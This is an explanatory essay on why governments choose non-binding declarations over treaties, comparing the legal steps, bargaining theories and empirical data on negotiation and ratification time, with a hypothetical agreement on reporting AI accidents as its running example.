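# Negotiation Speed and Contracting Costs: Why States Choose Declarations over Treaties

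## What steps does a treaty go through that a declaration does not?

Governments have two main ways to put an agreement in writing. They can conclude a treaty, which international law obliges them to perform, or adopt a non-binding text, such as a summit declaration or a code of conduct, which creates no legal duty to comply. The two can cover the same subject in nearly the same words, and often the same diplomats write them. Governments and scholars cited by Forteau (2024), in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, have observed that non-binding texts have become more common. One common explanation is that a declaration takes less time and trouble than a treaty.

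Contracting costs are the time, staff and political effort that states spend on drafting, negotiating, approving and later revising an agreement. An agreement that takes longer does not necessarily have higher contracting costs. A finished treaty can wait two years for parliaments while hardly anybody works on it, and a summit declaration can keep forty delegations up for three nights. These costs are a heavier burden for small foreign ministries than for large ones. The UN General Assembly acknowledged the burden of treaty-making in 1981 and asked for a new edition of the UN's drafting handbook. The UN's lawyers were also short of resources and took about 22 years to produce it. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) is meant mainly for states with little money and little expertise in treaty law.

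We need to identify the extra steps the law requires for a treaty before we can use data to test whether a declaration has lower contracting costs.

### What makes a text binding

The rules for treaties come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2(1)(a) defines a treaty as "an international agreement concluded between States in written form and governed ...". An agreement that meets this definition is a treaty regardless of its title or the number of documents it consists of.

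A document's title can wrongly suggest that it is, or is not, a treaty. In 2017 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty. In May 2025 it held that a document known as the Bata Convention, which Gabon invoked against Equatorial Guinea, was not a treaty.

Whether a text is a treaty depends on whether the states intended to bind themselves. The definition doesn't make this obvious, because "governed by international law" might mean only that international law applies to the text in some way. Forteau, a French lawyer, resolves the ambiguity from the drafting history. The lawyers who prepared the convention explained in 1966 that the phrase covered an intention to create obligations. In 1953, one of their predecessors, Hersch Lauterpacht, had already cited the Atlantic Charter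 of 1941 as a formal text that stated policy without creating legal rights or duties.

Lawyers disagree about how to establish that intention. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, has issued voluntary guidelines on this. Their drafter, Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, found two tests in use. Under the intent test, a lawyer asks what the states meant, and statements they made outside the text can settle the matter. Under the objective test, a lawyer judges by the document's subject, wording and context, whatever one of the states may say about its aims. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they can differ when a text is full of treaty language and a minister announced on the day that nobody was making a treaty. Forteau leans towards a third view, that the objective signs are evidence of intention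 and a lawyer needs them only where the text does not state its own status. These signs, none of them decisive alone, include the wording, the authority of the people who approved the text, the procedure each state followed at home and what the states did afterwards.

Drafters can head off the dispute by using the vocabulary that states associate with each form, which Hollis lists. Treaties have parties, articles and obligations; the parties "shall" do things, and the text "enters into force". Political commitments, Hollis's term for non-binding agreements, have participants, paragraphs and expectations; the participants "should" or "intend to" do things, and the text "comes into effect". No word on either list is decisive by itself, so drafters who want a non-binding text are safer if they also state outright that it creates no rights or obligations under international law.

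The International Law Commission, a body of jurists elected by the General Assembly to clarify and develop international law, is now considering, among other questions, how much weight such a sentence carries. Non-binding instruments appeared on its list of possible topics in 1996, but the Commission took up the subject in earnest only in August 2023, when it appointed Forteau as Special Rapporteur to prepare its reports on the topic. The first report followed in June 2024. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) proposed specific wording, but the Commission postponed the debate because a UN funding crisis had shortened that year's session. The third report, dated 3 February 2026 according to *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* (Oyarzábal, 2026), took into account states' comments and the judgment on the Bata Convention.

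The Commission has since provisionally adopted five short "draft conclusions". They cover written agreements between states, between international organisations, or between the two, that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The Commission chose intention as the main test, so an agreement is not binding unless the participants share an intention to be legally bound. They may state their intention expressly, but if they do not, a lawyer weighs all the evidence case by case.

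Forteau proposed that an express statement in the text should be "sufficient" to identify the intention. The drafting committee changed this to "normally sufficient". Its chair, Fife (2026), explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that other provisions might contradict the statement, and that members worried about leaving negotiators free to write a treaty and label it something else. In *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, Santalova, an assistant to one of the members, gives a clause sending disputes to a court as an example of such a contradiction. Some members wanted the express statement to create a presumption that the text is non-binding, and others opposed any presumption.

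A few texts are hard to classify as binding or non-binding. The Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct are non-binding by their own terms, except for one provision in each. Both came up in the debate through the Commission's parallel work on piracy. Forteau had argued in his third report that a binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty. Santalova reports that after hearing these examples, he promised to address such exceptional cases in the commentary.

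The list of signs for classifying texts that do not state whether they are binding is due in 2027, along with proposals on the indirect legal effects a non-binding agreement may have, for instance as a guide to interpreting a treaty. The project is not evidence that non-binding texts are quick to negotiate. Forteau proposed a paragraph mentioning the flexibility of their negotiation and adoption, but the committee moved the point to the commentary. One reason Fife gave was that the Commission's task was not to assess how practical such texts are.

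### Why soft law is a wider category

The term "soft law", often used in writing on this subject, covers more than non-binding texts. In the standard account, *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal describe legal commitments along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment is legally binding. Precision is how exactly the wording fixes what states must do. Delegation is how far states let somebody else, such as a court, interpret the rules, monitor them or settle disputes. Law becomes softer as states weaken it along any of these dimensions.

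So a treaty can be soft. It is weak on precision if its parties promise only to "cooperate as appropriate", and weak on delegation if they name no court or monitoring body. A declaration that sets a three-day deadline for reporting accidents is precise but carries no legal obligation.

Obligation is the dimension that affects the length of the process by changing its formal steps. A vaguely worded treaty needs ratification just as much as an exacting one. Vague wording may well shorten the bargaining over either a treaty or a declaration. A study that groups weak treaties with declarations as "soft law" therefore cannot show what governments gain by avoiding a treaty. Poland made a related point to the General Assembly's legal committee in 2022, when it asked that the Commission's topic not be equated with soft law, which is much broader.

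### One text on two routes

If forty governments wanted to agree to warn one another within three days of any serious accident involving an AI system, they would have to go through the following steps whether they chose a treaty or a declaration. A host government or an international organisation secures a mandate, which fixes the subject and who is invited. A small group writes a first draft. The delegations then bargain over how serious an accident must be, who receives the warning, and whether a government may withhold details for reasons of national security. Finally, they adopt a text.

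| Step | As a treaty | As a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, first draft, bargaining | Needed | Kept |
| Credentials | Full powers, unless office or practice makes them unnecessary (Vienna Convention, Article 7) | Shortened |
| Legal review | Substance and final clauses | Shortened |
| Translation | Every authentic language version has equal authority (Article 33) | Shortened |
| Adoption | Consent of all, or two thirds at a conference (Article 9) | Kept, under any rule the participants choose |
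| Authentication | Signature, initialling or another agreed procedure (Article 10) | Skipped |
| Signature | Binds at once, or leads on to ratification (Articles 11 to 14) | Skipped; any signing is political |
| Approval at home | Depends on each state's own law | Skipped, apart from internal clearance |
| Deposit of ratifications | With the depositary, as a rule (Article 16) | Skipped |
| Threshold and entry into force | As the treaty provides, otherwise consent of all (Article 24) | Skipped |
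| Registration | With the UN Secretariat (UN Charter, Article 102) | Skipped |

One small difference is that signing a treaty usually requires "full powers", a document in which a state authorises a person to act for it on the treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need one. Delegates whom their governments have accredited to a conference can adopt its text without one, but accreditation does not entitle them to sign. A minister for technology, who might lead a delegation on AI, would therefore normally need full powers to sign the accident treaty, unless the states concerned clearly meant to do without them. If the minister signed without authority, the signature would have no legal effect until the government confirmed it. The same minister can endorse a declaration without full powers, although the host will still want to know who represents each state.

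Legal review differs more. A treaty ends with final clauses, which govern matters such as signature, ratification, reservations (a state's opt-outs from particular provisions), amendment and withdrawal, and these require a good deal of expert attention. When a UN department prepares a treaty that the Secretary-General will look after, it must first send the draft final clauses to the UN's Treaty Section for comment. The forty governments can leave most of this out of a declaration. They still need a lawyer to check the text for a stray "shall" or a disputes clause, because "normally sufficient" leaves room for a badly drafted declaration to look like a treaty.

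Translation is similar. Once states have authenticated a treaty in several languages, the law presumes that its terms mean the same in each, so a slip in one version can give a state an argument in a later dispute. A slip in a declaration is merely embarrassing, so governments can check the text less thoroughly, or negotiate in one language and translate afterwards. They may still take just as much care over a declaration that ministers expect journalists to read closely.

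A treaty can be easier to adopt than a declaration. If the forty governments meet at an international conference and do not choose another rule, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the treaty, which is 27 if all forty vote. The Vienna Convention has no voting rule for declarations. A host that wants every government behind the declaration needs all forty to agree, so a single delegation can hold out for a change of wording. The host may instead let the objectors stay away and publish the text with fewer names, which is quicker but leaves a smaller group.

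### What happens to the treaty after adoption

With the declaration, the formal work is now over. The treaty still has some way to go.

The states first authenticate the text, fixing it as the definitive version. They may do this by signing or initialling it, and at the UN the General Assembly has often authenticated texts by resolution. The treaty then opens for signature. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signature alone can bind a state if the treaty says so or the negotiators agreed to it. For large treaties, a signature more often means the government supports the text and will seek approval for it.

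Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that had signed but not ratified the accident treaty would not yet have to report an accident, but it would arguably breach Article 18 if it dismantled the only office capable of receiving the reports.

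The forty states next seek approval at home, and international law lets each one set its own procedure. One government may be able to approve the treaty by itself, while another may need a vote in parliament. Colombia's procedure includes a review by its constitutional court. Ratification, strictly speaking, is the international act that usually follows domestic approval, by which the state formally gives its consent. That consent normally takes effect when the state deposits a document with the depositary, the custodian of the treaty. By 2003, the UN Secretary-General was the depositary for more than 500 multilateral treaties.

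A treaty may bind nobody even after some states ratify it. Article 24 lets the negotiating states decide when it enters into force, and they generally set a threshold. If they specify nothing, every negotiating state must consent before the treaty takes effect. Suppose 39 of forty states ratify within a year and the last state's parliament never votes. Under the default rule, the treaty never takes effect. With a threshold of twenty ratifications, it could take effect at the twentieth deposit, and each later state would join on the date of its own consent. Some thresholds depend on states' economic weight rather than their number. The 1989 founding text of the International Copper Study Group required acceptance by states with at least 80 per cent of the copper trade. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

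For example, the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas entered into force on 17 January 2026, almost 31 months after states adopted it on 19 June 2023, according to CASR's *Agreement on Marine Biological Diversity of Areas beyond National Jurisdiction*, a university research centre's page on the treaty.

The last step is registration. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, which publishes them. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot rely on it before UN organs, including the International Court of Justice. Registration does not delay a treaty, since it follows entry into force, but it gives a ministry one more task. States have no general duty to publish non-binding agreements. Forteau notes that a registered agreement may turn out to be non-binding, so registration does not prove that a text is a treaty.

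### How much of the saving is certain

A declaration certainly saves time after adoption, because the participants don't have to collect ratifications or reach the number needed for entry into force. The amount of time saved varies, since states may agree that signature alone will bind them, and such a treaty can enter into force on the day they sign it. Other treaties wait for parliaments because the negotiating states provided for ratification, often with their own constitutions in mind.

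Declarations may also be acquiring formal procedures. Hollis recommends that states set up an authorisation process to confirm that the text is non-binding, that this form is appropriate and that the foreign ministry knows about it. The guidelines list time pressure as one good reason for choosing a non-binding form. Russia and the Eurasian Economic Union already have internal rules on such agreements, and Santalova reports that France and Slovenia are preparing theirs. An internal sign-off is much less demanding than a parliamentary vote, but it means that declarations in some countries do not skip domestic approval entirely, and the same may become true in more.

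Comparing the day a declaration is adopted with the day a treaty enters into force can also mislead, because a declaration completes its procedure sooner but governments may not act on it sooner. Suppose a serious accident happens ten months after the conference. Under the declaration, the government concerned has made a political promise to report it but has no legal duty to do so. If the treaty has not yet entered into force, it creates no legal duty either, and under Article 28 it normally would not apply to the accident retroactively. The government could still choose to follow the treaty's text before it enters into force.

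No rule of treaty law requires delegates to spend longer negotiating the substance of a treaty, such as what counts as a serious accident, so a declaration is not guaranteed to reach adoption sooner. Having fewer final clauses and less checking should help, and governments may concede more readily when they are not taking on a legal duty. But they may also ask for more because the text is non-binding, or spend days on the wording because it is all they will get. Short negotiations over past declarations would not be enough to show that declarations are faster to negotiate, since governments may choose them for subjects on which they already agree. A fair test would compare texts on similar subjects among similar groups of states, and measure the time from mandate to adoption separately from the time after adoption.

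## Why might a non-binding text be cheaper to negotiate?

Treaty law does not require delegates to bargain longer over a treaty than over a declaration, so any time or effort saved before adoption has to come from how governments behave. International relations scholars have suggested several reasons why governments might argue less over a non-binding text. Most of this work is theoretical, and much of it covers categories broader than non-binding texts, so it can make such a saving plausible but does not establish how large it is.

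### Fewer approvals and fewer contingencies

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) gives the standard explanation. Lipson argues that governments design treaties to make their promises more credible by staking the nation's reputation on keeping them. An informal agreement puts less reputation at risk. Governments choose it to avoid the political obstacles of ratification, to keep the freedom to change or drop the deal later, and "to reach agreements quickly and quietly".

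Negotiations can go faster when few people know about them, because the negotiator has more freedom to trade concessions. A ministry that announces a treaty negotiation will hear from legislators, industries and other ministries, and each demand can become an instruction that the negotiator has to defend abroad.

The idea that informal agreements are easier to negotiate because they attract less attention does not fit summit declarations well. Lipson's category of informal agreements runs from oral deals to detailed executive agreements, some of which bind under international law. It includes the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis, which leaders settled in private, whereas a summit declaration may involve forty delegations drafting a text for publication. A declaration can still avoid ratification, but its drafters cannot expect to work unnoticed.

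Abbott and Snidal, who described legal commitments by their obligation, precision and delegation, based their reasoning about cost on transaction-cost economics. This field studies what people spend on making and enforcing bargains, as distinct from the price of whatever they exchange. Applied to states, it implies that precise, binding rules backed by a court reduce the cost of later dealings, because everyone knows the rules and the court can settle disputes, but cost more to agree on in the first place. Abbott and Snidal pointed out that earlier work on international institutions did not always separate the cost of creating rules from the cost of dealing with others under existing ones.

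They also drew on the theory of incomplete contracts. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what each party must do in every possible event. Almost every contract is incomplete, because nobody can foresee every event and clauses for the unlikely ones take a lot of work to write. The forty governments drafting an agreement to warn one another of serious AI accidents could spend weeks on who must report when the developer is in one country, the damage is in another and the model is free for anyone to download. If a government leaves that gap in a treaty, a court or a partner may later fill it in a way that creates a legal duty, so the government has a reason to settle the point now. In a declaration, it can leave the gap and see what happens.

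The size of the saving depends on whether a court or other body could fill gaps in the text. Lipson observed that domestic courts can complete incomplete agreements, whereas incomplete international agreements stay incomplete. On that view, a treaty with no body to interpret it exposes a government to little more risk than a declaration does, and the saving should be largest when the alternative is a treaty with compulsory dispute settlement. A vague text also does not prove that the negotiators were economising. Abbott and Snidal note that states that dislike unknown odds may prefer an incomplete agreement even if a complete one would cost nothing to write.

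Twenty years later, Abbott and Faude (2020) extended the argument from texts to institutions in *Low-Cost Institutions*. Their category includes informal clubs of governments, networks of regulators, and partnerships between governments and private bodies. On average, these cost states less to create, run, change and leave than treaty-based organisations do, and states give up less control over their own decisions. In the accident example, the cost of change would include any later conference to shorten the three-day deadline, and the cost of leaving would be the resulting diplomatic damage.

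Bargaining is only part of the cost of creation, which Abbott and Faude divide into what states spend dealing with one another and what each spends on approval at home. They measure neither, but they give a good example of low-cost change. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 governments quickly restructured the Financial Stability Forum, a network of financial officials that states had set up in 1999, as the Financial Stability Board.

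In 2003, states created the Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement for intercepting shipments of weapons of mass destruction, instead of amending the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The initiative was easier to negotiate, but it left them without legal authority to stop such shipments on the high seas.

Abbott and Faude regard treaties as the better choice where states disagree sharply over who gains, where cheating is likely, and where it is hard to detect. Bargaining over such subjects would probably take a long time whatever the form of the agreement, which is a further reason not to attribute the speed of past declarations to their non-binding form.

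### What American officials save

American practice shows more precisely where the savings occur. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, collected more than 3,000 non-binding agreements and joint statements involving the United States, and interviewed officials about how they make them. An agency that wants a binding executive agreement must get the State Department's approval before negotiating and send the department the finished text, and the government must then report the agreement to Congress. Non-binding agreements have traditionally faced none of these requirements. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which consults the State Department anyway, said the review takes one email each way, perhaps with a request to change "shall" to "intend to".

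A non-binding text may save the other country even more time. According to an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, agencies in Canada, Australia and India can sign only non-binding arrangements on their own. A binding agreement has to go to a higher level of government, "which can take years", and in Colombia it in effect requires an act of the legislature.

These officials were describing permission to negotiate and approval of the result. Bradley and colleagues do not measure how long the two sides spent negotiating a text, and some of the reasons officials gave them have little to do with time. The Environmental Protection Agency usually prefers non-binding agreements because it might lose the funding to do what it promised. Bradley and colleagues also say a non-binding text may be enough when the two sides already share the same interests and only need to coordinate.

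Leaders issue joint statements during or at the end of a short meeting, when there is no time for ratification. The meeting's length may therefore be at least as much a cause of the statement's non-binding form as a result of it.

Some of the American advantage is also shrinking. Since September 2023, a law that Congress passed in December 2022 has required the government to report and publish some of its non-binding agreements. Officials report an agreement after negotiating it, so the law should not directly lengthen the talks, but it makes their results harder to keep secret.

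In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) accept that a non-binding text may take less bureaucratic effort, but they mention this only under the least significant of their four theories, which deals with simple coordination problems. They put more weight on what happens when a state breaks its promise. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, and its partners gain less than it loses. States may therefore prefer a non-binding text when they expect this extra harm from breaches to outweigh the benefit of deterring some of them. If governments reason this way, a non-binding text should also save drafting time, because they have less need to protect themselves with exceptions and escape clauses.

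### Why states may bargain harder over a lasting deal

These accounts explain little about how long two governments will hold out against each other. Fearon addressed that question in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Earlier scholars had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another far into the future, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon agreed that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce. But he argued that states first have to choose which deal to enforce, and that a long future gives each state a stronger reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms are worth more.

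A simple waiting game illustrates the effect. Suppose two of the governments negotiating the accident agreement disagree about one clause. Government A wants a right to withhold details for national security reasons, and government B opposes it. Each would rather accept the other's version than have no agreement. Winning the clause is worth V more to either government than conceding it, and each loses c for every year without an agreement. They reach an agreement only when one side concedes.

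Government A can decide whether to hold out for another week by comparing the cost of a week's delay with V multiplied by the chance that B concedes during that week. If waiting is clearly worthwhile, A will not concede, and if it clearly isn't, A will concede at once. A drawn-out contest is possible only if the two amounts balance, which happens when B's chance of conceding, expressed as a yearly rate, is c/V. The same reasoning applies to B, so A also concedes at a rate of c/V. A concession by either government ends the dispute, so it ends at a combined rate of 2c/V, and the average delay is the inverse of that rate:

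expected delay = V / (2c)

Suppose c is 2 and the better version of the clause is worth 1 unit for each year the text lasts. If both governments expect the text to last two years, V is 2 and the average delay is half a year. If they expect it to last 20 years, V is 20 and the average delay is five years. Half of the disputes would end within about four months for the two-year text and about three and a half years for the 20-year text. In both cases, more than a third would outlast the average.

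The example assumes two equal sides with the same delay costs, which both know. It also assumes no discounting, so a benefit in 20 years counts as much as one today. The governments cannot compromise, and the life of the text begins only when they adopt it.

Fearon's own model includes discounting. Two deals are possible, worth x and y a year to one state and 1 − x and 1 − y to the other, with x larger than y. Having no agreement costs the states c₁ and c₂ a year, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. If neither concedes at the start, the average delay is:

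(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

The closer r is to zero, the more the states care about the future and the longer they wait. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one, and the states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The formula gives an average delay of one year, with a 63 per cent chance of agreement within that year. Halving the discount rate to 5 per cent would double the average delay to two years. These figures describe the game's slowest equilibrium. In others, one side may well concede at the outset.

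In this model too, states agree sooner on average if the gains from cooperation will disappear after a certain time, because holding out would waste much of the benefit. Fearon contrasted arms control and trade agreements, which states often expect to bind for the foreseeable future, with an agreement among central banks to stabilise a currency, which succeeds or fails within a limited time.

The argument's main weakness, as Fearon recognised, is its assumption that only two deals are possible. Governments arguing about a national security exception could limit it to military systems, or let a government delay disclosing details instead of withholding them. In standard models where the two sides know each other's position and can propose any compromise, they typically agree at once, however much they care about the future. When each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, the models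 give conflicting results. A state may hold out to show that it can manage without an agreement, so long delays are possible even when compromises are available. Making new offers can also be difficult for a government that must first win over its own ministries and interest groups.

Trade talks offer some evidence of strategic waiting. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Deadlines that negotiators announced for themselves did little to draw out final offers in this and later rounds. Fearon also lists technical complexity, scientific disagreement and the time governments need to build support at home as causes of delay, so strategic waiting was not necessarily the main one.

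Fearon compared lasting deals with short-lived ones, so his argument favours a declaration only if governments expect it to have a shorter life than a treaty. Lipson's point about flexibility gives them some reason to expect that, but governments can also write an expiry date into a treaty, and some non-binding texts have lasted. The non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975 eased Cold War relations between East and West, and Bradley and colleagues note that a large security organisation, the OSCE, grew out of it. A negotiator who expected a declaration to last that long would have as much reason to hold out over it as over a treaty. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff have since tested the link between duration and delay on actual agreements.

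Governments may also fight over a non-binding text because of its effects in other forums. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, examined how states use binding and non-binding rules against one another, mainly in the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. When powerful states disagree about who gains, each promotes its position in the forum that suits it best. A government negotiating a voluntary food standard might then worry that a trade court would consult the standard in a later case. Delegates who fear this have less reason to share information and try to persuade one another, and more reason to bargain as they would over a treaty.

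### A text may be cheap because it requires little

In Fearon's model, states that expect nobody to keep a deal have no reason to fight over its terms. Fearon expected such states to avoid bargaining, to discuss how they might make a deal enforceable, or to settle for vague agreements that serve some political purpose. If governments adopt a declaration within a week, the reason may be that they don't expect it to change what anyone does.

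In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), the American legal scholar Raustiala separates an agreement's legal form from its substance, which offers a way to keep these explanations apart. A text is either binding or not, but its substance varies by degree, from requiring changes of policy to restating what states already do. Monitoring provisions also vary by degree, and a binding agreement may have none.

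A study that finds declarations take less time to negotiate than treaties may show only that modest agreements take less time than demanding ones. Governments will need less time to agree to share information "where appropriate" than to agree to report every serious accident within three days and admit inspectors. A fair test would therefore have to match texts by how much they require of states, as well as by subject and participants.

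The Paris Agreement on climate change comes close to allowing a comparison of binding and non-binding wording within a single provision. Its drafters used "should" instead of "shall" for the commitment to cut emissions across the economy, which made that commitment non-binding even though it is in a treaty. The change of verb did not alter the size of the cuts. According to Bradley and colleagues, the Obama administration insisted on the non-binding form because it could not expect Congress to approve a binding one. The wording spared the administration a fight in Congress, but it is not evidence that governments bargained any less over emissions.

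Non-binding texts can be ambitious. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme was non-binding, and the United States waived sanctions to carry out its side. Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, cites research suggesting that non-binding agreements may be deeper and more ambitious than binding ones, although states generally comply better with the binding ones. A state may promise more if the consequences of failing are less severe. Where governments only want to exchange information, a modest text that is easy to negotiate may be enough.

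### What the expense of a treaty buys

Verdier, a political scientist, argues that governments put up with the costs of making a treaty because those costs help to deter cheating. Drawing on earlier writers, including Lipson, Abbott and Snidal, Verdier lists these "institutional costs" as the expense of negotiating and ratifying, inflexibility when the future is uncertain, the need for publicity, and slowness. A government that spends months consulting its ministries and uses up political favours to get a vote through the legislature gives its partners reason to think it will keep its promise, because one that meant to cheat would be less willing to go to the trouble. Governments that choose a non-binding text save this effort but learn less about one another.

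Some officials who spoke to Bradley and colleagues reasoned the same way. A former government lawyer recalled that the United States had preferred binding agreements when it wanted the other country "to pay attention to the agreement". In the talks that led to the American-Russian nuclear arms treaty of 2002, President George W. Bush first proposed a non-binding text, but President Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed.

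States that learn less about each other during negotiations may have to make up for it later, by watching each other more closely or starting with small promises. These burdens would come after adoption, so a comparison of negotiating times would not include them.

One reply is that governments make non-binding deals with like-minded partners, who need no such proof. Verdier finds this incomplete because governments that agree about everything would behave the same way without a text, while those that agree only in part still have to find out how far they can trust each other.

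Verdier's own solution is the freedom to change partners. A government whose partner cheats can cooperate with another state instead, so it does not suffer for long, and states with only a mild temptation to cheat can then sustain an informal arrangement. Verdier illustrates this with two centuries of security agreements, in which great powers used informal arrangements more freely when alliances were loose, as under the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe and after the Cold War, than when rigid blocs left them few other partners. The pattern fits the theory, though much else changed between those periods.

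Changing partners doesn't help if one of them is irreplaceable. If one of forty governments never reported its own accidents, the other thirty-nine could stop sending it warnings, but they could not find another government to report those accidents in its place.

Leaving an agreement vague can also lose countries more than they save in negotiation. In another part of Verdier's model, two countries face a series of events, and in each one country must take the better role and the other the worse. If the agreement clearly assigns the roles, the countries coordinate. Otherwise, both claim the better role and neither gets anything. Suppose the better role has a payoff of 5 and the worse one a payoff of −1, so that the pair gains 4 from each event the agreement covers. An agreement that covers only 60 per cent of events yields an average of 2.4 per event instead of 4. The negotiators save time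 by leaving the other 40 per cent open, but their countries lose an average of 1.6 per event until someone settles the roles. A vague treaty would cause the same loss, but negotiators may be more tempted to leave things open in a text that everyone expects to revise.

### When several cheap texts cost more than one treaty

Governments may have to negotiate a non-binding text more than once. Because the text is easy to change, they have less at stake in the first negotiation, but a government that lost an argument can also reopen it more easily. A fair comparison with a treaty counts the first negotiation, domestic approval and every later revision of each text over the same period. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

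| Cost in units of staff time | Treaty | Non-binding text |
|---|---|---|
| First negotiation | 10 | 5 |
| Approval at home | 4 | 0 |
| Each revision, including any approval | 8 | 3 |
| Total if states never revise either text | 14 | 5 |
| Total if states revise only the non-binding text, four times | 14 | 17 |
| Total if states revise both texts four times | 46 | 17 |

After three revisions the non-binding text has cost as much as an unrevised treaty, and a fourth makes it more expensive. But if states would have had to revise the treaty too, the non-binding text is cheaper, because even one revision raises the treaty's total to 22. This favours non-binding texts when the subject keeps changing, which is one reason given for the claim that they suit fast-moving technology. If the facts are stable and governments would reopen a non-binding text merely because they could, a treaty is cheaper.

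The delays in the waiting game add up in a similar way. Ten two-year texts in a row would cover the same 20 years as one long-lived text. If the two governments fought over the same clause every time, they would lose an average of half a year on each text, or five years in all, the same as they would lose on the single 20-year text. They would have their first agreement after six months instead of five years, which could matter a great deal if accidents were already happening. But they would save no time overall and would have to negotiate nine more times.

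Later rounds can be easier than the first because governments can start from the previous text and leave the settled clauses alone, which is why the table gives a revision a lower cost than a first negotiation. Guzman and Meyer argue that states can also change a non-binding rule without negotiating, by openly departing from it in the hope that others will follow, and that this may be more efficient than formal renegotiation. But the low penalty for departing also makes it easier for a state to exploit partners that still follow the rule. Guzman and Meyer therefore expect states to choose this route only when they think the useful changes will outweigh the abuses.

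Some American agencies combine binding and non-binding texts. A Defense Department official told Bradley and colleagues that the department concludes a binding umbrella agreement on matters such as liability and property rights, then adds non-binding memoranda or annexes for particular programmes. Because the department settles the legal questions once, it can agree the later additions without an extensive legal or political process each time.

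The Justice Department sometimes treats a non-binding text as a first step towards a binding one. In competition law, it tends to sign memoranda with countries such as China, India and Russia, with which it has less of a working relationship. One of its officials called them "trust-building exercises" that might later lead to binding agreements. By the table's figures, a non-binding text followed by a treaty costs 19 units, compared with 14 for the treaty alone, unless the earlier text makes the treaty easier to negotiate. The earlier text would have to halve the cost of negotiating the treaty, from 10 units to 5, to make up for its own cost.

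## How long do treaties take, and are non-binding texts measurably faster?

A declaration clearly saves time after adoption, but no one appears to have published a comparison of how long governments take to negotiate treaties and non-binding texts. Researchers have timed hundreds of treaty negotiations and thousands of ratifications. Their data show how long treaties take to negotiate and ratify, and which other features of a negotiation could make one form look faster than the other.

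### How long governments negotiate

Data on negotiating time across many subjects are fairly recent. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a database of 170 agreements and recorded how long the talks lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used 168 agreements to test several possible causes of delay. She found that when an intergovernmental organisation had made the first proposal, negotiations took longer on security but less time on other subjects. A declaration that starts from a UN draft might therefore move faster than a treaty that starts from one government's draft, whatever the legal force of either text.

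Trade agreements are easier to study because governments negotiate many of them and usually announce when talks start and end. The economists Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, searched news archives for these announcements and dated the talks for 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. The average negotiation took 28 months. They measured up to the date leaders announced a deal, often weeks or months before the official signature. Lawyers use some of that interval to turn the political deal into a contract, so the data leave out a step where a declaration probably does save time.

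To find out what prolonged the talks, Moser and Rose used a Cox proportional hazards model. The hazard is the rate at which negotiations that are still going on reach a deal:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

h₀(t) is a baseline rate after t days of talks. Each x is a feature of the negotiation, such as the number of partners, and each β measures how much that feature raises or lowers the rate. A negative β means slower talks. The number of partners enters the model as a logarithm with a β of −0.642, so doubling the number of partners multiplies the rate by 2 to the power of −0.642, or about 0.64. The table converts the four main results into percentages in this way.

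| Change in the negotiation | β | Effect on the rate of reaching a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many partners | −0.642 | 36 per cent lower |
| Partners from more than one region | −0.687 | 50 per cent lower |
| Twice as much trade relative to GDP | 0.585 | 50 per cent higher |
| Twice the income per person | 0.245 | 19 per cent higher |

By the same formula, forty partners would reach a deal at about 15 per cent of the rate of two partners. This is a rough extrapolation, and negotiating over warnings about AI accidents differs from negotiating over tariffs. But if the number of governments has an effect close to this large, comparing a treaty between two neighbours with a declaration by forty governments would show very little about how legal form affects speed.

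The global trade rounds also grew longer as more governments joined. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Kennedy Round of the 1960s had 62 participants and took 37 months, and the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, had 123 participants and took 91 months. The agenda grew too, so these rounds don't show how much of the delay came from the number of governments.

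Moser and Rose's figure of 28 months is probably too low as a guide to how long a new negotiation will take, because they included only signed agreements and left out talks that had collapsed or were still under way, which had no end date. When they wrote in 2012, the Doha Round of global trade talks had run for more than ten years without a deal.

Even completed negotiations vary widely in length. India and Sri Lanka signed a trade agreement in 1998 after 26 days of talks, while Australia and South Korea took 5,072 days, or almost 14 years, to sign theirs in 2014. Both agreements are treaties, so binding form doesn't explain the difference. Among 198 trade agreements since 1990, the median time from the start of talks to signature was about 645 days.

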